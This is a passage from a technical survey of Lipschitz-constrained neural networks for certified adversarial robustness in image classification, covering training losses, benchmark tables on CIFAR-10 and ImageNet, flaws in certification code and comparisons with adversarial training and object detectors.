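*Lipschitz-Margin Training* is an early method that adds √2·ε·L to every wrong class's score and lets L change during training. The network can therefore lower the loss by either enlarging the margin or shrinking L, which is why too large an ε is harmful. An image at distance r from the decision boundary has a margin of at most √2·L·r. If r is less than ε for every image, no image can reach the target margin of √2·ε·L, and the network can remove the shortfall by shrinking L to zero, which makes it a constant function.

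With a suitable target, the training raised the median certified radius of a small network from 0.012 to 1.02. An attack on the ordinarily trained network needed a median change of 0.97 to succeed, so the radius proven for the network trained with the target was larger than the distance at which the ordinary network actually failed. Much of the improvement came from a tighter bound. The bound was about 40 times the steepest slope the researchers could find in the ordinary network, and 1.4 times in the network trained with the target.

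Larger networks were harder to certify. For a 16-layer wide ResNet on SVHN, the median certified radius was only about 0.03. When the researchers replaced some strided convolutions with 2×2 average pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution, and trained for a radius of 0.1, the median rose above 0.08, but clean accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

**GloRo** (2021), by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, handles the target through the extra class introduced earlier, which acts as an "abstain" option. For an image whose predicted class is y, the score of the extra class is

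F_⊥ = max over j ≠ y of (F_j + ε·K_yj), with K_yj = ‖w_y − w_j‖ · K.

Here w_j is the last layer's weight vector for class j, and K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of all the earlier layers. The product K_yj is an upper bound on how much y's lead over j can change per unit of distance. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one.

Using K_yj instead of √2·L can give a larger radius. If w_y and w_j are perpendicular unit vectors, then ‖w_y − w_j‖ = √2 and both give the same radius. If the unit vectors are 60° apart, the difference has length 1, and the certified radius is 41% larger for the same margin.

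The extra class depends only on the closest competing class at any given time. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that this becomes inefficient when there are many classes, since pushing one competing class down can let another take its place. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the second-highest class changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the images early in training, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

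Their replacement, **EMMA** (efficient margin maximisation), gives every rival its own handicap:

loss = −log( e^(F_y) / Σ_i e^(F_i + ε_i·K_yi) ),

where y is now the correct class. The radius ε_i is the distance up to which the network is currently certified against class i, (F_y − F_i)/K_yi, but never less than 0 or more than ε.

Suppose the correct class scores 0.5, three rivals score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the full handicap ε·K_yi is 0.2. The first rival is ahead of the correct class, so it gets no handicap, as in ordinary cross-entropy. The second trails by 0.1, so it gets a handicap of 0.1, and its adjusted score ties with the correct class. The third trails by 0.3, so it gets the full 0.2 and an adjusted score of 0.4. Training therefore focuses on classifying the image correctly before increasing its radius, and the handicap stops growing once the image has reached the target against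 a rival. The training procedure must treat ε_i as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise the second rival's term would reduce to F_y, and that rival's own score would drop out of the gradient.

The EMMA loss brought modest gains, which were mostly larger with more classes. Compared with the best earlier GloRo loss in the same network, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet.

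**Logit annealing** comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, who used it to train BRONet. An earlier method subtracts a multiple of the margin from cross-entropy, which rewards every image for a larger margin without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz-limited network has too little capacity to give all images large margins, so training should spend less on those that already have them. Their loss is

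−t · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature. With β = 2, for example, the extra factor is 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 and 0.01 for one with p = 0.9.

They support the capacity argument with a lower bound on the average margin loss. The bound rises as the network's capacity falls, and the capacity is at most L/τ times the average length of an image, where τ is the margin the loss requires. But a CIFAR-10 image has a length of nearly 30, so for L = 1 and margins below 1 the capacity limit exceeds 30, and the lower bound on the loss is far below zero. Since the loss is never negative, the bound gives no information at realistic margins. The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the unlimited reward and 0.284 with annealing.

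Annealing's effect on accuracy again depends on the dataset. For the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points at radius 36/255 and lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by 1.2 points at 36/255 and 2.1 points at 108/255.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Most papers in this field report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A 1-Lipschitz network needs margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to certify predictions at these radii. The table lists some of the best networks of each kind, with figures from Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. LiResNet is a later version of the network by Hu, Zou and colleagues, with a single convolution in each residual block.

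| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original training images only* | | | | | | |
| Cayley | 2021 | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| LOT | 2022 | 18M | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| CPL | 2022 | 236M | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 2022 | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 2023 | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
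| LiResNet | 2024 | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| *With generated training images* | | | | | | |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

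Without generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 12 points in five years, and clean accuracy rose by 10. Because both rose, the newer networks are better overall and don't just trade one kind of accuracy for the other.

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, 10 points below BRONet, but at 108/255 it certifies 49.0% of the images against BRONet's 42.5%. No network trained without generated images, including LipNeXt, does better at that radius. AOL's accuracy drops by 23 points between radius 0 and 108/255, while BRONet's drops by 39. AOL's training favoured large margins, so it classifies fewer images correctly, but those images tend to have larger certified radii. AOL would rank near the bottom if the networks were compared only at 36/255.

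Similarly, for the two LipNeXt networks trained without generated data, quadrupling the number of parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2 points, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a large network becomes robust on its training images but less so on new ones. They point to the small size of CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images.

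It is hard to tell from such a table which change produced which gain. The 2021 Cayley network is much smaller than BRONet and has a different design and loss. To isolate the effect of layer type, Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same LiResNet design, with the same loss and generated images. At 36/255 the results ranged only from 76.4% (LOT) to 78.3% (BRONet's layer). Cayley layers reached 77.7%, 16 points above the original Cayley network. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the slower layers needed so much memory that the researchers had to make some networks shallower. The LOT network, for example, had two layers in its main part instead of twelve. Still, the type of layer seems to matter much less than the design, the loss and the data.

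Network design alone can matter a lot. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained three kinds of network at several depths, all with EMMA and 256 channels. With 12 blocks on CIFAR-10, the plain convolutional network certified 59.2% of the images, a conventional ResNet 60.0% and LiResNet 66.3%. With 18 blocks, LiResNet certified 66.6% and the ResNet 60.1%, while training of the plain network did not converge. The same paper includes a LiResNet with 5 million parameters that certifies 64.4%, the same as the CPL network with 236 million.

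The unconstrained ResNet-18 of Chiron and colleagues has 92.95% clean accuracy, 8 points above the best 1-Lipschitz network trained without generated images. The largest LipNeXt nearly matches the ResNet-18 at 92.7%, but it has many times as many parameters and was also trained on generated images. An unconstrained network with the same advantages would probably do better, so this comparison understates the gap between constrained and unconstrained networks.

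### Generated training images

The generated images come from diffusion models, which produce new pictures resembling their training images by gradually removing noise. In these experiments, the diffusion model learned only from the classifier's training images, so it added no outside photographs or information about the test set.

Hu, Zou and colleagues used generated images early on and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 points, from 66.9% to 70.1% at 36/255. BRONet later used 4 million generated images on CIFAR-10, 80 times the number of real ones. Its certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255, and its clean accuracy rose by 5.6 points. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt gained 6 points at 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. The extra images helped most at large radii, where LipNeXt had shown robust overfitting. With them, the larger LipNeXt networks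 did better than BRONet at every radius.

On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, adding one million generated images to the training set raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 40.2% to 49.1%. On ImageNet, adding two million raised it from 37.6% to 40.7%. The gain may be smaller on ImageNet because it already has over a million real images, so the generated ones less than tripled the training set.

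Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. If generated images had the same effect, BRONet's 80-fold increase in training data, a little over six doublings, would have added about 30 points instead of 8. Generated images may help much less than new photographs because they derive from the same 50,000 originals, or the rule may not hold for this kind of network and training set. In either case, closing the remaining gap with generated images would take much more data.

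### ImageNet

Certifying ImageNet classifiers took longer, partly because 224×224-pixel images need much more memory. Hu, Zou and colleagues reported the first deterministic results in 2023. They found that networks with Cayley, BCOP and SOC layers did not easily fit into memory at that size. This table gives their result and later ones at 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
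|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 86M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86M | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt's advantage over BRONet depends on whether BRONet was trained on generated images. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained without them, but only 0.5 points higher than that of BRONet trained with them. In the latter comparison, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher, but it uses 23 times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet, so it might have improved further with them.

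All of these networks are much less accurate than unconstrained ones. An ordinary ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, classifies about 76% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

Part of BRONet's gain in certified accuracy over LiResNet came from pooling, but more than half came from its new loss. Lai and colleagues added their changes one at a time. The loss raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Replacing a learned 1-Lipschitz downsampling layer with ℓ2-norm pooling, which preserves more of the distance between inputs, then raised it to 37.1% and raised clean accuracy from 47.8% to 48.8%. The new orthogonal layers brought certified accuracy to 37.6%.

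Hu and colleagues also trained separate networks for a radius of 1, about seven times 36/255. For each test radius, they set the largest radius in the training loss to 1.5 times that value. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt had 41.0% clean accuracy and certified 22.4% of the images at radius 1, while LiResNet had 18.8% clean accuracy and certified 14.2%. Training for the larger radius lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points.

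### Does scale keep helping?

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks stopped improving as they grew, and the main claim for LipNeXt is that it keeps improving. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained many versions on a random 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. They first kept the depth at 32 blocks and widened the network. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the network in each row below has about twice as many as the one before.

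| Channels | Parameters | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64M | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 128M | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256M | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512M | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1B | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of width added between 1.6 and 2 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. The gains from depth shrank as the networks got deeper. With 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 16 blocks added 2.3 points, from 16 to 32 added 1.5, and from 32 to 64 added 0.7. At 128 blocks, certified accuracy was 26.8%, slightly lower than at 64. When Hu and colleagues varied the depth and width of networks with one billion parameters, 32 blocks did best with 30.0%, but the shallowest and deepest networks were both within 1.5 points of that.

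The results support the claim for width, at least up to a billion parameters on this subset. On all 1,000 classes, doubling from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255. If the gain at radius 1 stayed at 1.3 points per doubling, going from 22.4% to 30% would take about six more doublings, or roughly 128 billion parameters. More training data could change that rate, but Hu and colleagues leave training on much larger image collections to future work.

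### Which results are comparable?

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, is the most recent 1-Lipschitz image classifier in Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial. Chiron and colleagues later looked for a Lipschitz bound at which a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Their most robust version on CIFAR-10 has 76.93% clean accuracy and 63.06% certified accuracy at 36/255, and does not set a record.

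*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines Lipschitz-limited convolutions with random noise inside the network. It reports 72.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 40.7% certified accuracy at radius 1, both at the lower of the two noise levels tested. These numbers are higher than LipNeXt's, with nearly twice the certified accuracy, but they are of a different kind.

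The guarantee is also different because it applies to scores averaged over the random noise, and a program can only estimate those averages by running the network many times. The proof also seems to have a gap. Dhar and colleagues state that each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and that a stack of such blocks does too. By the product rule, ten blocks could have a constant of up to 1,024, which would make the certified radii 512 times smaller than reported. Their results therefore shouldn't be compared directly with LipNeXt's.

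Randomised smoothing, which is older and better established, gives probabilistic guarantees. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. Hu, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it certifies more ImageNet images than their LiResNet at the same radius. But it needs about 100,000 extra runs of the network per image to limit the chance of a false certificate to 0.1%, so researchers usually test it on only 500 images. LiResNet certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

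Certified accuracies, even deterministic ones, are hard to compare without knowing the radius, training data and network size. AOL and BRONet swap ranks between radii of 36/255 and 108/255. Training on generated images adds 6 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, more than the difference between LiResNet and the best LipNeXt without them. The closest match in the CIFAR-10 table is between the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt and the 68-million-parameter BRONet, both trained without generated images. LipNeXt certifies 0.6 points more at 36/255, 2 points more at 72/255 and 3.4 points more at 108/255, with nearly identical clean accuracy. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance, since certified accuracy typically varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points when Chiron and colleagues repeated their training three times at each fixed bound.

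## What do the guarantees cover, and how do these networks fare under attack?

No attack can change a prediction within a correct certified radius, even if the attacker has the network's weights and designs the attack for that network. Certified accuracy, unlike robust accuracy, can therefore fall only if the certificate is wrong.

The certificate is also available when the network is in use, because calculating it doesn't require the correct label. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), which introduced GloRo, defines robustness without reference to the correct label. A network is globally robust at ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it either predicts the same class for both or abstains on at least one. Without the option to abstain, only a constant classifier could meet this condition, since two images on opposite sides of a class boundary can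 be arbitrarily close together.

Making a network abstain is easier than changing its label. A system in use sees only the altered image, so it must compute the certified radius from that. If the original has a certified radius R, a change of length ε leaves the altered image with a radius of at least R − ε. With R = 0.2 and ε = 36/255 ≈ 0.141, the label cannot change, but the radius may drop to 0.059, which is below ε, in which case the network abstains. To be sure of keeping both the label and the certificate, the original needs a radius of at least 2ε. The BRONet trained without generated images certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255, so no attack of that size can change their labels. Only the 57.2% that it certifies at 72/255 are also sure to keep their certificates.

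### Changes outside the guarantee

An ℓ2 certificate says little about ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, as noted earlier, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes of ℓ2 length 1.74, which is 12 times the usual test radius. In general, a change of at most a to each of d numbers can have an ℓ2 length of up to a·√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius r covers every ℓ∞ change up to r/√d:

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Covers in ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | Covers in ℓ∞, ImageNet |
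|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 0.28/255 |
| 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |

An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 on ImageNet covers an equal change to every pixel value only if that change is less than a tenth of one brightness level. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover an attacker who changes a single pixel value by 36 levels, which the usual ℓ2 budget allows.

Designers can certify robustness in ℓ∞ directly from the layers' ℓ∞ norms, but making layers orthogonal does not keep those norms at 1. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 preserves every ℓ2 length, yet it can turn a change of 0.1 in each of two inputs into a change of 0.141 in one output. Multiplying the norms of ten such layers gives a bound of 1 in ℓ2 and 32 in ℓ∞.

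Many harmless changes are also larger than any of these radii. If a vertical edge between black and white runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels from 0 to 1 in three channels. This change has a length of √96 ≈ 9.8, about 70 times the usual radius. The certificates therefore don't guarantee that the network will still recognise the shifted picture.

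A certificate also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 that certifies 46.12% of the test images at a radius of 0.141. Only 35.95% are both certified and correct, so more than a fifth of the certified predictions are wrong. On MNIST, where the network makes few mistakes, 95.74% of the test images are certified at a radius of 0.3, and 95.40% are both certified and correct.

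Certified accuracy is also measured on a particular set of test images. Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *Optimising Network Architectures for Provable Adversarial Robustness*, bound the error rate on new images from the same source by adding √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) to the measured rate, where n is the number of test images and 1 − α is the confidence level. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this is 1.4 percentage points, so the choice of test images adds little uncertainty.

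They also found that training with a norm penalty alone gives weak guarantees. They trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 and penalised the product of the layer norms. Without the penalty, the upper bound on the error rate was 100% at an ℓ2 radius of 1/255. The strongest penalty raised the error on unaltered images from 14.5% to 17.6% and lowered the bound to 53.7% at 4/255, a ninth of the usual test radius. Replacing the network with ten smaller ones, each scoring one class, lowered the bound to 48.5%.

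### When the certificate is wrong

The proof behind a certificate is about real numbers, but a program computes the certificate and can introduce errors. Tobler and colleagues examined the code published with GloRo and found three ways to make it certify predictions that are not robust.

The worst problem was in the power iteration that estimates each layer's norm. After every round, the code should rescale the vector to length 1, but it divided by the length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. This matters only when the layer's weights are tiny. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector has length 10⁻¹⁰ after one round, and dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ leaves its length at 0.09 instead of 1. It shrinks again in the next round. The code's estimate for this layer was 6% too low, and the error can be much larger for smaller weights.

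Tobler and colleagues used this to fake a robust model. They trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Halving the input to a ReLU halves its output, so the two changes cancel and the network behaves the same, but the estimated Lipschitz constant fell sharply. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, yet the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Someone could publish such a model as robust, and anyone who checked it with this code would get the same false result.

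The second flaw was in how the code handled ties. GloRo's abstain class takes the highest score that any rival class could reach within the radius, so the code has to leave the predicted class out of that maximum. Instead, it left out every class that tied for the top score. If all the scores are equal, no rivals remain, the abstain class gets a score of minus infinity, and the code certifies the prediction at every radius. But such an input lies exactly on a class boundary, where an arbitrarily small change can alter the prediction. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

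The third flaw came from floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited precision and range. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the smallest that the 32-bit format handles normally, the computed Lipschitz constant rounded to 0, which makes the certified radius infinite.

Power iteration would be a problem even without these errors, because it approaches the norm from below. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 1% too low, the estimate for the whole network is 18% too low and every certified radius is 22% too large. Stopping early is reasonable during training, when the norm is only a guide, but the final certificate needs an upper bound on the norm.

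Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification says. The program uses Gram iteration to compute upper bounds on the norms. It uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To save time, it shortens some of them to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also computes upper bounds on square roots, using a method that starts above the true value and never drops below it. The program computes the layer bounds once and then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify each prediction.

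On networks trained in good faith, the more rigorous certification lowered certified accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points on MNIST and 0.22 points on CIFAR-10 compared with the original code. The flaws therefore don't suggest that published accuracies are badly inflated. They matter when an attacker supplies the model or the input, which is the case certificates are meant for.

The repair's bounds took 17 minutes to compute for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the one trained on CIFAR-10. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 57.7%, far below that of the convolutional designs. The proof also assumes that the network computes its scores exactly, but in use the network makes rounding errors. No one has yet produced a certificate of this standard for a network like BRONet or LipNeXt.

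### How far attacks get

For a correct certificate, attacks can only show how much robustness the proof leaves out. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives AutoAttack results in ℓ2 for the largest SLL network in the CIFAR-10 table above. Next to its certified accuracy they look like this:

| ℓ2 budget | Certified | Under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 5.5 |
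| 72/255 | 55.7% | 65.4% | 9.7 |
| 108/255 | 47.1% | 60.2% | 13.1 |

The share of images that are truly robust lies between the two columns. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced SLL, reports a difference of up to 21.7 points at a radius of 1. A LiResNet trained with generated images shows the same pattern at the smallest budget, 36/255, with 87.0% clean accuracy, 82.3% under AutoAttack and 78.1% certified. No attack of that size, including future ones, can reduce this network's accuracy below 78.1%, which is higher than the SLL network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

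The difference grows with the budget partly because the certificate assumes that the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. If it actually falls at three quarters of that rate, an image with a certified radius of 0.1 is safe to 0.13, and one with a radius of 0.4 is safe to 0.53. The unproved distance is four times as large for the second image. Meunier and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their CPL networks in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), suggesting that the effective Lipschitz constant is smaller than the proved one. But they attacked the networks with only 10 steps of PGD, which may have missed adversarial examples.

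Massena and colleagues saw the same widening gap between certified and measured robustness in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which applies Lipschitz limits to networks that label every pixel of an image. They ran several attacks designed for this task on pet photographs and kept the most damaging result for each image. They note that the worst-case output change assumed by the certificate becomes less achievable as the budget grows, and that attacks may also fail to find the worst case. The first explanation means the network is more robust than its certificate guarantees, while the second means the attacks overstate its robustness, and AutoAttack results alone cannot distinguish the two.

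Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks that in principle close the gap. Each network's score has a gradient of length exactly 1 around the boundary, so near the boundary the score equals the distance to it, and the certificate equals the size of the smallest successful attack.

### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training is far ahead on the most common test, ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The top model on RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues, keeps about 74% accuracy. Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet at the same budget and compared it with networks that other groups had trained for ℓ∞ certificates using SABR and STAPS, which track the range of values each unit can take.

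| Network | Trained for | Clean | Attacked, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Attacked, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader | attacks, ℓ∞ | 93.7% | – | 73.7% | none |
| BRONet | certificates, ℓ2 | 81.6% | 68.8% | 21.0% | 42.5% at 1.95/255 |
| STAPS | certificates, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | – | 62.7% at 2/255 |
| SABR | certificates, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.0% | – | 35.7% | 35.3% at 8/255 |

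The last figure for BRONet is its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, converted to ℓ∞.

BRONet's 21.0% accuracy under attack is consistent with its guarantee, because the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes four times as large, in ℓ2 distance, as the largest radius at which Lai and colleagues certified it. An ordinarily trained network scores 0.0% at this budget, so the Lipschitz limit gives some protection well beyond the certified radius. At 2/255, BRONet does slightly better under attack than STAPS, but its certified share is 20 points lower because the conversion from ℓ2 allows for a worst case in which the attacker changes every input value in the most harmful direction.

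The comparison with the RobustBench leader is uneven because this BRONet was trained without the generated images the leader had, and to increase margins in ℓ2. But even SABR, which trains for this ℓ∞ budget, has less than half the leader's robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is over 40 points lower. Anyone mainly concerned with ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 currently has to choose between a network that has resisted all known attacks on about three quarters of the images and one that is provably robust on about a third.

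More computing power alone is unlikely to take adversarial training much further. Brau and colleagues report that the leading network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a trend to such results. The trend levels off at around 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leading network used.

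### An object detector without a certificate

A certificate for an object detector would have to cover the boxes it draws around objects, their labels, and the final step that discards overlapping boxes. Hardly any certified detectors exist. Median smoothing, a relative of randomised smoothing, gives guarantees for boxes and labels but needs about 2,000 runs of the network per image. Lébé and colleagues instead used Lipschitz limits in LipSSD only to make attacks harder.

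They rebuilt SSD's convolutions as orthogonal layers and replaced ReLU with GroupSort. They also limited the Lipschitz constant of the part that predicts classes, but not of the part that predicts box positions, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks handle such numerical predictions. A variant called SLipSSD multiplies each convolution's output by a factor that depends on its numbers of inputs and outputs, which loosens the limit and improves performance on unattacked images.

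The attacks were white-box and used ℓ2 budgets. Two versions of PGD, with 40 steps each, targeted the class predictions and the box positions. Other attacks were designed to make the detector miss objects, detect ones that weren't there or mislabel them. The score is mean average precision, from 0 to 100, which counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The datasets are Pascal VOC (everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object), KITTI (street scenes for autonomous driving) and LARD (simulated views of runways from landing aircraft).

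| Dataset, ℓ2 budget | Network | Clean | PGD on classes | PGD on boxes | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
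| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

These budgets are smaller than they look. The KITTI and LARD images have 1024×1024 pixels, so an ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by about a seventh of a brightness level. An attack of this size ruins the ordinary SSD's performance on LARD, and LipSSD still loses more than three quarters of its score there.

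On clean images, LipSSD loses 22 points on Pascal VOC, 3 on KITTI and less than 1 on LARD. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to learn on Pascal VOC. The orthogonal layers also prevented them from starting with weights pretrained on a larger dataset, as is usual for detectors. Training took about twice as long as for SSD, but the trained network runs at the same speed.

On Pascal VOC, at a larger budget of 5, SSD with adversarial training scored 64.1 on clean images and 16.8 under PGD on classes. SLipSSD, with the Lipschitz limit but no adversarial training, scored 65.1 and 2.7. Adversarial training was the stronger defence against this attack on its own. Combining the two gave a clean score of 61.2. The combination did slightly worse than adversarial training alone against the two PGD attacks used in training, but 1.6 to 15.3 points better against all four attacks not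 used in training. That fits the idea that a Lipschitz limit, unlike adversarial training, is not tied to particular attacks.

A second detector, FCOS, behaved similarly. With Lipschitz limits, its score on KITTI under PGD on classes rose from 35.1 to 69.0, while its clean score fell from 78.7 to 74.7. The evidence is weaker than for classifiers because there is no certificate to give a lower bound on the score under attack, and no standard set of attacks like AutoAttack to give an upper bound.

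### Lipschitz limits combined with randomness

Dhar and colleagues designed HyCAS to provide both a certificate and high accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. Each block processes its input in three parallel streams. One removes high frequencies and then convolves, one applies an ordinary convolution divided by its estimated norm, and one uses random filters. Each stream then multiplies a copy of its output by random numbers between 0 and 1 and adds the result back. This step at most doubles any difference between two inputs.

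For each image, HyCAS uses the larger of two certified radii. One comes from randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the image, and the other from the margin and a claimed Lipschitz constant of 2. With a noise level of 0.25 and 100,000 samples, standard smoothing cannot certify a radius above about 0.95, even if the network gives every sample the same label. Yet the reported certified accuracies for HyCAS at that noise level and radius 1 are 36.5% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet. Those figures must depend on the Lipschitz certificate, unless they come from an optional variant that smooths two smaller versions of the image separately.

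That certificate has problems beyond the stacking of blocks described earlier. The training procedure includes a step that could repair the stacking error, which multiplies the blocks' bounds together and scales down the last layer until the total is at most 2. However, this shrinks the margins by the same factor, so a large product would leave very small radii. The norms are also uncertain. HyCAS estimates some of them with a few rounds of power iteration, and for the random filters it averages two-round estimates over a batch. Neither the estimates nor their average can exceed the true norm, so the layers may stretch distances more than the proof assumes.

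Dhar and colleagues report that HyCAS reaches 70.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞, compared with 57.5% for the smoothed network it builds on. On a set of chest X-rays, it kept 86.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 74.2% for adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy. But they trained with random noise for the certified results and with adversarial examples for the attack results, so the figures don't show that a single trained network has both the certified robustness and the resistance to attacks.

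The attacks also held the network's internal noise fixed while building each adversarial example. Dhar and colleagues argue that this keeps the gradients meaningful. They acknowledge that attackers have often broken other randomised defences by averaging over the noise, which the reported attacks don't do. The X-ray result is therefore probably too favourable, by an unknown amount.

HyCAS is also slow. A ResNet-50 takes 4.6 milliseconds per image, and the HyCAS version takes 68.3. At that speed, the 100,000 runs needed for one certificate would take almost two hours. Dhar and colleagues certified only every hundredth ImageNet test image.

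## Does smoothing before downsampling make a network harder to attack?

A Lipschitz limit applies equally to all patterns. Smoothing before downsampling addresses a specific weakness of layers with a stride, which can turn a fine pattern into a broad one.

### How sampling disguises a pattern

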